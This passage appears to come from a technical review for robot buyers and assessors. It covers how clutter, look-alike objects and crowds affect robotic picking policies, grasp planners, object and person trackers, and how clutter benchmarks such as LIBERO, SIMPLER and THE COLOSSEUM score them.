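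A system with a separate step for identifying the target seems to do better in clutter. *TiPToP* (2026) describes one in which a vision-language model names and outlines the objects, a grasp network proposes places to grip, and a planner works out a path. Its developers and an outside team compared it with π0.5-DROID, a VLA fine-tuned on 350 hours of robot demonstrations. In simple scenes the VLA did slightly better, succeeding in 27 of 40 trials while the modular system succeeded in 22. In scenes with distractors, the modular system succeeded in 27 of 45 trials and the VLA in 12.

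The developers ran the cleanest comparison, in which the robot had to put crackers on a tray. The modular system succeeded in all five trials at each of three levels of difficulty. The VLA succeeded in three of five at the first two levels and in none at the third, where similar snacks surrounded the crackers. The gap was smaller but still clear in the outside team's distractor scenes, where the modular system succeeded in 17 of 35 trials and the VLA in 9. In Guru and colleagues' benchmark, the modular system lifted the target from among close neighbours nearly twice as often as the best policy, though its results also worsened as the clutter grew.

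A breakdown like the one above requires labelling hundreds of videos, and a vendor may be tempted to leave that to a model. Guru and colleagues tested this on the same 611 attempts, giving each model a picture of the target and eight frames from the video. Google's Gemini 3.1 labelled 193 attempts as successes, more than twice the true 92, mainly because it mistook 74 failed grasps for successful ones. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version for robotics, labelled only 21 as successes. An assessor should ask who or what judged the outcome of each trial.

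### Losing the target behind other objects

A nearby object that covers part of the target hides some of the evidence of what the target is and where its edges are. Rasouli and colleagues report results separately for scenes with and without occlusion. Each figure appears to be the successes in that group as a percentage of all trials, although the researchers discuss the figures as success rates within each group. CogACT's figures, 35% without occlusion and 13% with it, add up to its overall success rate of 48%, and the same sum works for π0, SpatialVLA and Octo.

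The columns must therefore be shares of all trials. The 13% depends partly on how many scenes had a hidden target, which the table does not give. If the target was hidden in 27.5% of scenes, CogACT succeeded equally often with and without occlusion. OpenVLA's entry for occluded scenes, 0.920, must be a misprint, since the policy succeeded in only 26% of trials overall. With 0.092 instead, the sum is correct.

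The curves that plot success against the hidden share of the target are better evidence. All the policies' success rates fell steeply at first, then levelled off once roughly 20% of the target was hidden. π0's fell more than CogACT's at the start but settled at a higher level, and SpatialVLA had no successes at the highest level of occlusion. Because the test excluded targets that were more than half hidden, it provides no evidence about objects at the bottom of a pile. A vendor that describes its test scenes as "partly occluded" could mean 5% or 50% hidden, and most of the drop in success may occur between those two levels.

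Occlusion can also begin during the pick. *AnyGrasp* (2022) describes a system for finding grasps in piles of unfamiliar objects and notes that the approaching gripper blocks the view of the target. The system could update its grasp as objects moved, but it was fragile at this stage. The paper suggests that the system needs a sense of touch.

Some systems move objects that are in the way. The planner in *TiPToP*, for example, can add a step to move a drinks can that blocks a packet of crackers. This helps with the task, but the robot also deliberately handles objects that nobody requested. If one of them is a glass jar, the handling claim has to cover it too.

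### Hitting the neighbours

In simulated trials by Rasouli and colleagues, CogACT succeeded in 48% of trials but in only 10% without touching a distractor, so about four in five of its successes involved contact. The researchers counted any touch, however light, as a collision.

SpatialVLA collided least of the three policies that attempted every task. The researchers suggest this is because its developers optimised it for spatial understanding. That may be part of the reason, since about 35% of its successes were free of contact, compared with 21% for CogACT and 20% for π0. But it touched nothing in 32% of trials and succeeded in only a quarter of those, so some of its low collision rate seems to come from trials in which it never got far enough to hit anything.

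Collisions look much rarer in the table of 611 attempts, where they account for only 4%, but the table counts a collision only if the robot went for the right object and failed because it hit a neighbour. A robot that knocked over two bottles and then lifted its target would count as a success. The same behaviour could give a collision rate of 4% or 87% depending on the definition, so a buyer needs to know how each vendor counted collisions before comparing their figures.

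A collision during one pick can also make a later pick fail. *Efficient and Accurate Candidate Generation for Grasp Pose Detection in SE(3)* (2022) reports an experiment in which a robot tried to clear 150 objects from a table in batches of ten. It removed 144. It had knocked the other six out of its reach or view while grasping something else. A warehouse robot could push an item off a bench in the same way, but in this test that would count only as one object not picked.

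### Losing the grip, and losing the object afterwards

Even when the robot reaches the right object, clutter can prevent a good grip. Two fingers hold an object only if friction keeps them from sliding. The textbook condition is that the line between the two contact points must lie within an angle φ = arctan(μ) of the direction straight into the surface at each contact, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The line can be off by up to about 22 degrees when μ = 0.4, but only about 11 degrees when μ = 0.2, as on a slippery surface. Neighbouring objects often block the best directions, so the robot has to use a grip with less margin.

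A planner can avoid every neighbouring object and still drop the one it grasps. In *GraRe*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to re-rank grasps that other software had proposed and ranked by its own confidence. In the scenes where re-ranking replaced a bad first choice with a good one, about 48% of the original choices would have hit something. About 50% would have hit nothing but needed more friction than the researchers' limit of 0.4.

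In simulation, two VLAs with almost equal overall success rates failed to grasp the target at different rates, CogACT in 40% of trials and π0 in 29%. According to Rasouli and colleagues, this is because CogACT reaches the right object more often but grips it less well, while π0 grips well but is worse at finishing the task. By subtraction, about 24% of π0's trials and 13% of CogACT's failed at some point other than grasping. Policies with the same score can therefore need different safeguards, because an object dropped during transport may land outside the bin, where people walk, while a failed grip usually leaves the object where it was.

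A robot that notices a failed grasp can try again, but the modular system in *TiPToP* looks at the scene once, plans, and then carries out the plan without checking. In one task with red cubes, it succeeded in one trial of five because it could not retry a slipped grasp, while the VLA succeeded in all five. The developers also analyzed 173 separate trials, of which 55 failed. They attributed 31 of the failures to grasping, 13 to errors in the estimated shapes of objects, 6 to misidentified or badly outlined objects, and 5 to the planner.

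Some problems occur only after the robot lifts the object. *AnyGrasp* reports 25 lifts of a long, heavy object, which slipped in the gripper 16 times, including 3 failed grasps. When the software favoured grips near the object's centre of gravity, it slipped 11 times, with 2 failures. In most of these slips the object moved in the gripper without falling. A success rate would not record that movement, but it matters when the object is an open bottle or a sharp instrument.

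A gripper can also pick up too many objects at once. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande et al., 2026) describes a system that checks each pick by measuring how far its fingers have closed. In rare cases it lifted several tangled car parts together, and the check did not detect the extra parts. The researchers put them back by hand. A similar check might also miss a hospital robot delivering two packs of a medicine instead of one.

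Failures after the grasp hardly appear in the lifting tasks of Guru and colleagues, because the simulation stops as soon as the target is in the air and so cannot record a later drop.

### Whether different policies fail in the same scenes

If two policies failed in different scenes, an operator could use one as a backup for the other. Rasouli and colleagues conclude that the policies they tested are complementary, and report that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with π0. But π0 succeeded in 47% of all scenes, so the overlap would be about the same if the two policies succeeded independently of each other.

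The overlap cannot be that small given the researchers' other figures. At least one of CogACT, π0 and SpatialVLA succeeded in about 67% of the scenes. CogACT's 48% and π0's 47% add up to 95%, so both policies must have succeeded in at least 28% of the scenes, or 58% of CogACT's successes. The 45% is most likely a share of the scenes in which any of the three succeeded, as in the researchers' diagram. In that case, CogACT and π0 both succeeded in about 30% of all scenes, compared with 23% expected by chance. The two policies have different strengths, but they also tend to fail in the same scenes.

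Guru and colleagues found a stronger pattern when they compared π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero in the same 1,000 scenes. All three policies succeeded together in 38 scenes, compared with about five expected if their successes had been unrelated. Even so, at least one of the other two failed in 103 of the 141 scenes where π0.5 succeeded.

The difference between the studies may have several causes. Rasouli and colleagues mixed six tasks, and the policies were good at different ones. CogACT did better at moving objects, while π0 did better at stacking and at two of the three placing tasks. Guru and colleagues compared the policies on a single task, with scenes that ranged from nearly clear to very crowded, so all three could do well in the same easy scenes. Low success rates also make a shared pattern look stronger, because chance alone would produce few joint successes.

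Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies they tested failed in clutter because of their training data. All the policies had learned from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations recorded on the same type of robot. Guru and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, count the objects close to the target in 396 random demonstrations. Of these, 14% had none, and only 69 (about 17%) had four or more. The policies had therefore trained on few scenes like those in which they failed. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The three main policies of Rasouli and colleagues also shared their training data, but their overlap was weaker. The modular system, which does not learn from robot demonstrations, also got worse in clutter. Fine-tuning on cluttered scenes, one of the remedies discussed later, tests the idea more directly.

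Joint failures matter most to an operator considering a backup policy. In the scenes Rasouli and colleagues tested, all three policies failed together about 33% of the time, compared with the 21% expected if their failures were independent. Succeeding in the other 67% would require choosing the right policy for each scene in advance, and the study does not provide a way to do that. A second VLA is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a barcode reader.

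### Grasp planners in full bins

Robots can also pick from a bin using a dedicated grasp planner, so a buyer should not judge all robots by the results of VLAs. A grasp planner has a narrower task than a VLA. It takes a depth image and returns a ranked list of places where the gripper could take hold, usually on any object in view.

Some grasp planners handle clutter well. The planner in *AnyGrasp* cleared piles of more than 300 objects that it had not trained on, and 93.3% of its attempts succeeded. Two volunteers using a similar two-finger tool, who were not allowed to adjust their grip by feel, succeeded in 93.9% of attempts. Dex-Net 4.0, an earlier planner, succeeded in 72.2%. AnyGrasp succeeded in every attempt with snacks and soft toys but in only 81.5% with hardware. It also did worse than people on deliberately awkward shapes, because it repeated grasps that had already failed. When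 objects scattered outside the work area, a person pushed them back.

Clutter still lowers these planners' success rates. In the 2022 experiment in which six objects rolled away, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts with single objects and 82% in dense clutter. *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) reports 99.8% for an object on its own and 96.6% for the first ten objects taken from a bin of 20. The 96.6% figure leaves out the last ten objects, which matters because planners usually take the easiest objects first, so success rates are highest at the beginning, according to the review *Grasp Learning* (2022). The review recommends also looking at the completion rate, the share of trials in which the robot emptied the bin.

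In experiments by Töper and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz, the method whose attempts succeeded most often removed the fewest parts. Each bin held 50 identical car parts. The first method recognised each part from a stored 3D model and used grasps that an engineer had defined in advance. It succeeded in 229 of 231 attempts (99.1%) but removed only 51% of the parts before it had no grasps left to try. The main problem was parts near the walls, where the gripper could not reach any prepared grasp without hitting the bin. The second method used a network that proposed new grasps for each scene. It emptied every bin, but only 46% of its attempts succeeded. A combination of the two, which switched to the network when the prepared grasps ran out, also emptied every bin. When an engineer had supplied the initial grasps, 84% to 92% of its attempts succeeded, depending on the part.

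Tarsi and colleagues also use stored 3D models, in a system that handles small industrial parts. They report that more than 96% of its attempts succeeded for each of three kinds of part, over 1,000 cycles. They separately count the cycles in which the system stopped because it found no collision-free grasp. A vendor that left out this second count could report a high success rate for an arm that often stops without attempting a grasp.

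Yuan and colleagues tested three grasp planners on a real arm in ten cluttered scenes, with up to 30 attempts in each. One planner succeeded in 73% of attempts but cleared only one scene, while another succeeded in 68% and cleared seven. When the researchers re-ranked the grasps the planners proposed, 87% to 91% of attempts succeeded. Two planners then cleared all ten scenes and the third cleared nine. The original planners had proposed good grasps but often ranked them too low.

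| System | Scene | Attempts that succeeded | What the robot cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Töper and colleagues, prepared grasps | 50 identical car parts per bin | 99% | 51% of parts |
| Töper and colleagues, network only | the same | 46% | all parts |
| *AnyGrasp* | piles of varied, unfamiliar objects | 93% | 99.8% of objects |
| Yuan and colleagues, original ranking | ten mixed scenes for each of three planners | 68–73% | 11 of 30 trials |
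| Yuan and colleagues, new ranking | the same | 87–91% | 29 of 30 trials |

New products are still difficult to grasp. On a standard benchmark that scores proposed grasps from 0 to 100, the best planner that Yuan and colleagues tested scored 75 in scenes with objects from its training set and 32 in scenes with unfamiliar kinds of objects. A warehouse whose stock changes every week should therefore ask for results on items that the planner was not trained on.

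A method that suits a bin of identical parts can also be dangerous in a mixed one. When the combined system of Töper and colleagues fails to recognise anything, it grasps whatever remains in the bin as a last resort, on the assumption that everything there is a target. The researchers say that users can switch this step off if foreign objects are likely, as they would have to for a bin that holds shampoo and drain cleaner.

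Results are much weaker when the robot must find particular items in a set order. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in a 2025 robot picking competition. It could use fingers, suction or a magnet, and it moved objects that covered its target. In ten laboratory rounds it retrieved an average of 68% of the objects in the bin within the time limit. In the three competition rounds it picked 2, 1 and 11 objects, of which 1, 1 and 8 were in the right order. Program errors spoiled the first two rounds. Otherwise, the usual causes of failure were look-alikes, such as black gloves and a black T-shirt, transparent objects, and small items in the corners of the bin.

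The 68% is the share of objects retrieved within a time limit, and the 93% for *AnyGrasp* is the share of attempts that succeeded, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much having to find a named item lowers performance. But an arm that fills orders has to find named items, the harder task that Yu and colleagues attempted.

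## Tracking one object among similar ones

If the named item or the robot moves, the robot must keep locating the item after first finding it. An arm must stay aimed at one bottle while the gripper pushes the neighbouring bottles about, and a robot that follows a nurse must find her again in every new camera image. The software that does this is a *tracker*. Among similar objects, it can make an *identity switch*, in which it starts following a distractor instead of the target.

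### How a look-alike takes over

Most trackers store the target's appearance from a first image, in which a person or a detector has marked it, and then search the next image for the region that best matches. Many then update the stored appearance, because the target turns, changes size or moves into shadow.

Siamese trackers, popular around 2018, are a simple example. One neural network, φ, turns both the stored picture of the target, z, and the area to search, x, into grids of numbers. The tracker slides the grid for z across the grid for x and computes a score at each position:

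f(z, x) = φ(z) ⋆ φ(x) + b

Here ⋆ stands for the sliding comparison and b is a constant. The tracker takes the position with the highest score as the target's new position, so it will switch to another person if that person scores higher in even a single image.

In *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) traced this weakness to the training data. Earlier developers had trained their networks on pairs of images from the same video, where most of the area around the target was plain background. The networks learned to tell objects from background, which is much easier than telling two athletes apart. Zhu and colleagues added pairs that showed two different objects of the same kind, labelled as not matching.

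They also changed the search. Their tracker collects the candidates that score above a threshold but lose to the chosen target, and stores them as known distractors, d₁ to dₙ. It then chooses the candidate p with the highest value of

f(z, p) − α̂ × (weighted average of f(dᵢ, p))

where α̂ sets how much a resemblance to known distractors counts against a candidate. Suppose a nurse has turned sideways and scores 0.80, while a colleague in the same uniform scores 0.84. If the colleague's average resemblance to the stored distractors is 0.95, the nurse's is 0.60 and α̂ is 0.5, the nurse ends with 0.50 and the colleague with 0.365. The tracker stays with the nurse.

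The same formula can also make an error permanent, because each wrong choice makes the next one more likely. The stored distractors are the high-scoring candidates that the tracker did not choose. If it chooses the colleague once, it stores the nurse as a distractor, which lowers her score in later images, and it blends the colleague's appearance into its stored picture of the target.

A tracker's confidence score may not show that it has lost its target. Zhu and colleagues found that an older tracker's score could stay high after the target had left the picture, because the tracker had settled on another object. Their own tracker's score fell when it lost the target, and the tracker then widened its search area step by step.

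### Trackers with a memory

Newer trackers store several images. SAM 2, a model from Meta that outlines a chosen object throughout a video, stores the first image, with an outline the user supplied or approved, and the six most recent images, with outlines it drew itself. It compares each new image with all seven, draws three possible outlines, estimates the accuracy of each, and keeps the one with the highest estimate.

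*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) explains how this memory fails. SAM 2 replaces its oldest recent image every time a new one arrives, even while the target is out of sight. At 30 images a second, the six recent images cover a fifth of a second. Once the nurse has been behind a trolley for longer than that, only the first image still shows her. If the tracker instead outlines the colleague for a fifth of a second, six of its seven images mark the colleague as the target. In one of the paper's test videos, SAM 2 moved from a partly hidden zebra to its neighbour. In another, it never found a bus again after something hid it completely.

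DAM4SAM, a modified version of SAM 2, divides the memory by purpose. Three places hold recent images, which it refreshes every fifth image and never while the target is missing. The other places hold the first image and up to three images in which the tracker followed the target correctly while a look-alike was near. DAM4SAM finds these images by examining the outlines that SAM 2 rejected, because they often include the look-alike shortly before the tracker switches to it. It draws one box around the chosen outline and another around the chosen and rejected outlines together, and suspects a distractor if the first box has less than 70% of the area of the second. It stores the image only if SAM 2's estimated accuracy is high and the outline is roughly its usual size.

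The distractor memory helped only with the last condition in place. Without a distractor memory, the overall score on videos with distractors was 0.667. Storing every image with a suspected look-alike, including badly outlined ones, lowered the score to 0.644, while storing images under the last condition raised it to 0.694.

### Why a good average can hide a switch

The most common measure of tracking is *overlap*, the area shared by the tracker's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a complete miss. Videnović and colleagues use *robustness* to mean the share of images in which the tracker still has the target. Some tests instead record the *time to loss*, which depends on a rule for when a target counts as lost.

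Suppose two trackers follow the nurse for ten minutes. One draws tight boxes, with an overlap of 0.85, for nine minutes, then follows a visitor for the last minute, when its overlap is zero. Its average overlap is 0.765. The other draws looser boxes, with an overlap of 0.75, but never leaves the nurse. Ranking by average overlap places the tracker that switched to the visitor above the one that stayed on the nurse.

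The same thing happens in real results. Videnović and colleagues took 808 videos from existing benchmarks and built a test set, DiDi, from the 180 in which at least a third of the frames contained a sizeable region that resembled the target.

| Tracker | Average overlap while tracking | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ODTrack | 0.740 | 0.809 |
| DAM4SAM | 0.727 | 0.944 |
| SAM 2.1 | 0.720 | 0.887 |
| SeqTrack | 0.714 | 0.718 |

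ODTrack drew the most accurate boxes but lost the target in 19% of images, more than three times as many as DAM4SAM. The overlap column leaves out images in which the tracker had lost the target, so switching to a similar object cannot lower it. Ordinary test videos also understate the differences between trackers. ODTrack beat SeqTrack by 2% on LaSOT, a standard benchmark, and by 15% on DiDi.

Robustness is the better guide, but it counts an image as lost whether the tracker reports no target or outlines the wrong object. The first failure gives the robot a reason to stop, while the second keeps it moving, so an assessor should ask for separate figures.

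Robustness also depends on which version of the software the robot runs. The full DAM4SAM handled about 12 images a second on a data-centre processor. Adding DAM4SAM's memory to a tracker designed for mobile devices gave a robustness of 0.858. A vendor that quotes the full model's 0.944 should be able to show that the robot runs that model.

### When the tracker steers the robot

DiDi tests *passive tracking*, in which the tracker processes a recorded video and its errors do not affect the next image. In *active tracking*, which includes the embodied visual tracking described earlier, the tracker steers the robot, so each error affects the next image. *End-to-end Active Object Tracking and Its Real-world Deployment via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that passive trackers connected to a simulated moving camera soon lost the target and hardly ever recovered. One had relied on the camera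 staying nearly still between images.

Distractors make tracking harder. In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a passive tracker attached to a simple controller followed its target in every trial when the simulated room held no distractors. With more walking figures in the room, passive trackers more often followed whichever figure had just blocked the view. The robot then turned away with the wrong figure, and the true target seldom came back into view. In a recorded video, the camera would not have turned with the tracker's mistake, so the target might have reappeared and the tracker could have found it again.

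Zhong and colleagues trained a tracker in simulation against distractors that learned to work with the target. The distractors earned more reward for appearing at the target's expected position. With four scripted distractors, the tracker earned 61% of the reward of a reference tracker given the true positions of all agents, while ATOM, a passive tracker, earned 25%. Adding two randomly walking distractors to training had only marginally improved older active trackers.

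The trained opponents are also useful for testing. The researchers' own tracker followed its target to the end in 54% of trials with four scripted distractors but in only 44% with two trained ones. Random passers-by are therefore a weak test, even in large numbers. A tester can instead ask people to cross in front of the target and then walk off in another direction.

*Visual servoing* applies the same idea to an arm. If s is the target's current position in the image and s* is the desired one, such as midway between the fingers, the textbook controller moves the camera with velocity

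v = −λ L⁺ (s − s*)

where λ sets the speed and L⁺ is a matrix that converts an error in the image into a movement. The arm repeats this until the error is close to zero. Nothing in the equation depends on what the object is. If the tracker switches from shampoo to conditioner, s jumps to the conditioner and the arm centres on it just as precisely. A small final error shows only that the arm reached the object it was tracking.

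An approaching gripper can hide the target, so the tracker must also be able to find it again. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) tested this with a VLA that used a tracked outline to find one person's own object, making the target invisible for different lengths of time. On one robot set-up, the tracker found the right object again in over 95% of trials after up to 4 seconds, but in only about two-thirds after 8 seconds. The system took in less than one image a second, so 4 seconds meant three missing images, and a tracker that overwrites its memory 30 times a second could do worse.

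### Following one person among others

Most recent policies for following people report results on EVT-Bench, a set of simulated indoor scenes with walking figures. It has three tasks, each with 1,405 test episodes. The robot follows a person who is alone, a described person among others, or the person it saw first among others. An episode succeeds if it ends with the robot facing the target from 1 to 3 metres away. *DobotTrack* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines published results with its own.

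| Policy | Success, person alone | Success, described person among others | Success, first person seen | Collisions, described person among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual servoing with an object detector | 43% | 11% | 15% | 6% |
| TrackVLA | 85% | 58% | 50% | 6% |
| ReferTrack | 89% | 73% | 74% | 8% |
| DobotTrack | 90% | 73% | 71% | 8% |
| LightNav-0 | 92% | 83% | not reported | 5% |

The best policies now perform similarly when the target is alone, but other people in the scene still lower their scores by 9 to 27 percentage points. Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because about 23% of episodes had a different outcome when Lee and colleagues tested the same model again. They also found that the public test software set up the human figures and the target's identity only for the first episode of each run, so later episodes could show the wrong people or use the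 wrong target. They corrected this in their own tests, but it is unclear how many published results it affected.

None of the columns counts identity switches. A robot that followed a stranger for a while and then found its target again would still count as a success, and a failure may be a switch, a lost target or a collision. Lee and colleagues also ran a scripted controller that had access to everyone's true position. It failed in 13% of episodes with distractors and collided in 5%, so not every failure comes from confusing people. The collision figures do not measure harm to bystanders, because Deng and colleagues count only collisions with the target person, and Lee and colleagues note that their logs do not identify who was hit.

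An average over time can mislead here as well. Deng and colleagues compared DobotTrack with a version that had learned only to copy movements, not to outline the target. With distractors, both versions followed correctly about 83% of the time. But the simpler version succeeded in 56% of episodes and collided in 17%, while the full version succeeded in 73% and collided in 8%.

Physical tests are rarer. In *USS*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 320 trials with a walking humanoid robot and policies trained only in simulation. They designated the target with a written description, a point, a box or an outline, and tested each method 20 times in each of four scenes. Every trial succeeded in a narrow corridor with no other people. In another scene, two people wore black tops and differed only in their trousers. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when someone drew a box around the target,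 but in only 9 of 20 when it had just the description, even though the description fitted only one of the two people. The way staff point out the person to follow can therefore matter as much as the tracker. A trial failed if the robot switched to someone else, or if it turned away and lost the target for more than five seconds, so the 11 failures may include both.

*Follow-Bench 2.0* (2026) adds measures that EVT-Bench largely lacks, including social comfort and how well the robot handles other people blocking its view of the target. It places the robot in simulated 3D crowds and tests following from the side as well as from behind.

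### Switches per hour, and what the robot does meanwhile

An assessor needs to know how often the robot switches to the wrong person or object, how long the switch goes unnoticed, and how the robot moves in the meantime. Published results seldom give switches per hour, but an assessor can roughly estimate this rate from how often the target disappears and how often the tracker then resumes with the wrong person.

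In *TPT-Bench* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), students pushed a cart with cameras behind a chosen person through canteens, markets and metro stations at busy times. The person disappeared from view 2,177 times in 5.3 hours, about once every nine seconds. In LaSOT's videos of people, this happens about once every 70 seconds. If a tracker resumed with the wrong person after one in 100 disappearances, the robot would switch people about four times an hour in such crowds. At one in 1,000, it would switch about once every two and a half hours. A hospital corridor is probably quieter, but its staff often wear the same uniform, which could make them harder to tell apart.

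Trackers that follow everyone in view give each person a number, and a count of "identity changes" can refer to two different errors. If the target gets a new number, the robot has lost its target and can stop or search. If the target's number passes to someone else, the robot follows that person. The tracker tested in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) kept track of the target for an average of 21 seconds in videos averaging 176 seconds. In one video, it changed the target's number three times in 1.4 seconds.

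In *Face versus Body Tracking for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), longer memory helped when people were out of sight for a long time, but not when the tracker gave one person's number to another. Correcting those errors required *re-identification*, a separate comparison of people's appearance, which improved whole-body tracking. Matching uniforms would make that comparison harder.

A switch can go unnoticed for any length of time. The five-second rule in the tests by Xie and colleagues works because an observer can see who the target is. A robot that has stored a visitor's appearance as the nurse's has no such observer, and its tracker's confidence may stay high as it follows the visitor down the corridor. The nurse may notice that the robot has gone, or a check that does not depend on appearance, such as a badge reader, may catch the error.

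Even when the tracker does report a loss, the robot may keep moving. In simulation, the controller used by Xie and colleagues can carry out the next step of its previous plan when no camera shows the target. *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that predicts the lost person's route from a map and drives to meet them. In 20 minutes of trials, people or obstacles blocked its view seven times, for 1 to 7 seconds each. It found the person again five times, taking up to 10 seconds. At a walking pace of 1 metre a second, it could travel 10 metres in that time toward someone it could not see. The robot in *RPF-Search* (2025) chooses between overtaking the people who block its view and following them. It found its target in 92% to 100% of trials in three simulated scenarios, but searching this way brings it close to bystanders.

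Training can make this behaviour more dangerous. Lee and colleagues improved their policy with movements from a controller that always had the target's position, so it kept commanding pursuit even when the robot had lost sight of the person. The policy learned to speed up without seeing the target, and collisions rose sharply until the researchers removed most of those examples. An assessor can test for this by having someone step between the robot and its target, then recording the robot's speed and how far it travels before it stops or finds the right person again.

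## Choosing a benchmark and reading its score

Vendors often support a claim about clutter with a score from a public benchmark, a set of tasks that other developers can also run. The seven benchmarks compared here differ in what they change about a scene, how they add distractors and what they count, so an auditor has to know how a score was produced before relying on it.

In early clutter tests, a laboratory had a real robot pick objects from a real bin, then counted the successful grasps and the objects left over. Because each laboratory chose its own objects, results were hard to compare. Shared collections of objects such as YCB helped, but lighting, cameras and workspaces still differed. The Amazon Picking Challenge, first held in 2015, avoided the problem by bringing the teams' robots to one site. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies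 in Simulation*, point out that such sites need continual upkeep. Most benchmarks now run in simulation.

### What the main benchmarks change

SIMPLER, the simulator that Rasouli and colleagues used for their clutter tests, imitates two common laboratory set-ups. Its developers, Li and colleagues, tuned the simulated arm until it moved like the real one under the same commands, so policies trained on real robots can run in the simulator without retraining.

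*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) varies 14 factors in 20 simulated tasks, from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher. A policy first learns each task from 100 demonstrations in unchanged scenes.

LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks from 2023, has become the most common test for VLAs. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that its test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible shifts in object positions. Their version makes larger changes, as do *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

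The two remaining benchmarks test policies trained on real robots of one type. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboLab-120, a set of 120 pick-and-place tasks in a realistic simulator. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) uses physical robots at seven universities and research institutes, where evaluators compare two policies at a time on tasks and scenes they choose.

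| Benchmark | What changes | How distractors enter | Setting | Trials | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE COLOSSEUM | 14 factors, including colour, lighting, camera, friction and mass | drawn at random from 78 household objects, placed in preset areas | simulation, with four tasks repeated on a real arm | 25 per factor | change in success rate |
| SIMPLER | scene, lighting, policy under test | testers choose; Rasouli and colleagues drew 1 to 12 from 61 objects | simulation | about 1,500 in the original study | success rate, mainly for ranking |
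| LIBERO-Plus | seven kinds of change | drawn at random from 416 objects absent from training | simulation | usually one for each of 10,030 variants | success rate |
| LIBERO-PRO | objects' appearance, positions, wording, task, surroundings | no separate distractor test | simulation | 50 per task | success rate |
| LIBERO-X | five levels, each adding to the last | irrelevant objects from Level 3, look-alikes from Level 4 | simulation | 10 per task | success within 1.1 times the average human time |
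| RoboLab-120 | task, wording, number of objects | part of each scene | simulation | 10 per task | success rate, partial credit, logged errors |
| RoboArena | whatever the evaluators choose | no fixed rule | real robots | over 600 paired trials in all | ranking |

An auditor should first check whether the tested policy is the one the vendor would install. Developers usually train a policy on simulated demonstrations before testing it on LIBERO or THE COLOSSEUM, so the score is for a retrained copy, while the installed policy has learned from different data. SIMPLER and RoboLab-120 can test a policy without this retraining, but only for the robots they simulate. MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, described earlier, is a better test of crowding right around the target than a benchmark that scatters a few extra objects across a table.

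### The distractor result and the overall result

Vendors tend to quote the overall score, and the result for distractors can be quite different.

| Benchmark | Result closest to a distractor score | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| THE COLOSSEUM | distractors among the three most harmful changes | success down 30% to 50% across factors, over 75% with several combined |
| SIMPLER | CogACT fell from 74% to 48% in the clutter that Rasouli and colleagues added | strong agreement with real robots on which policy is better |
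| LIBERO-Plus | 78% on Layout tasks for the best policy in the original study | 80% for the same policy |
| LIBERO-PRO | none | from above 90% on LIBERO to as low as 0% |
| LIBERO-X | 29% with look-alikes for π0.5, the best of five policies | 65% at Level 1, 18% at Level 5 |
| RoboLab-120 | success fell for most policies as the number of objects rose | 28% for π0.5, the best of five policies |
| RoboArena | none | ranking of seven policies |

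Besides distractors, the two most harmful changes in THE COLOSSEUM were to the target's colour and the lighting. Distractors most reduced the performance of policies that had not been trained on a wide range of real images. The policies tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may perform better.

The Layout score in LIBERO-Plus covers two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. Fei and colleagues also tested each change separately. Adding objects reduced success only slightly for five of the policies, including π0, but moving the target reduced it sharply. A buyer who wants to know about distractors therefore needs the two results separately, and the Layout score in a vendor's report combines them.

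At Level 4 of LIBERO-X, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of tests with look-alikes but only 7% with unfamiliar kinds of target. The 29% reflects more than the effect of look-alikes, because each level keeps the changes from the levels below. π0.5 had already fallen to 36% at Level 3, which rearranges the scenes and adds irrelevant objects.

Overall LIBERO-Plus scores have risen since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its policy, about two points higher than π0.5. It also states that its method alone does not solve large rearrangements of objects, the part of the benchmark most similar to a restocked bin.

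### Passing the test from memory

If a bottle of shampoo stands in the same spot in every demonstration and every test, a policy can pass by moving to that spot without finding the bottle. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found that part of LIBERO makes this possible. In each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object, one of its four suites, the robot must put a named grocery item in a basket. The task files allow the item to start anywhere in a square of 5 by 5 centimetres. But the starting positions supplied with the benchmark spread over less than 2 centimetres, and in six tasks the item always starts in the same spot.

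Their measure of this is the *placement radius*, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all the target's starting positions:

R = min over c of (max over s of ‖x(s) − c‖)

Here x(s) is the target's position in starting state s, and c is a candidate centre for the circle. If the gripper can tolerate an error of at least R, a single memorised point c is good enough for every test. The ten grocery items had placement radii between 0 and 1.2 centimetres. An auditor can compute these radii from the benchmark's files without running a robot.

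The researchers then tried this on one task, using a simple programmed controller with no camera and no instruction. They gave it the task's number and the average position of the item and the basket, and it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When they drew the item's position from the whole 5-centimetre square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. The same controller succeeded in all 30 trials once it received the true position, so the new positions were not harder in themselves.

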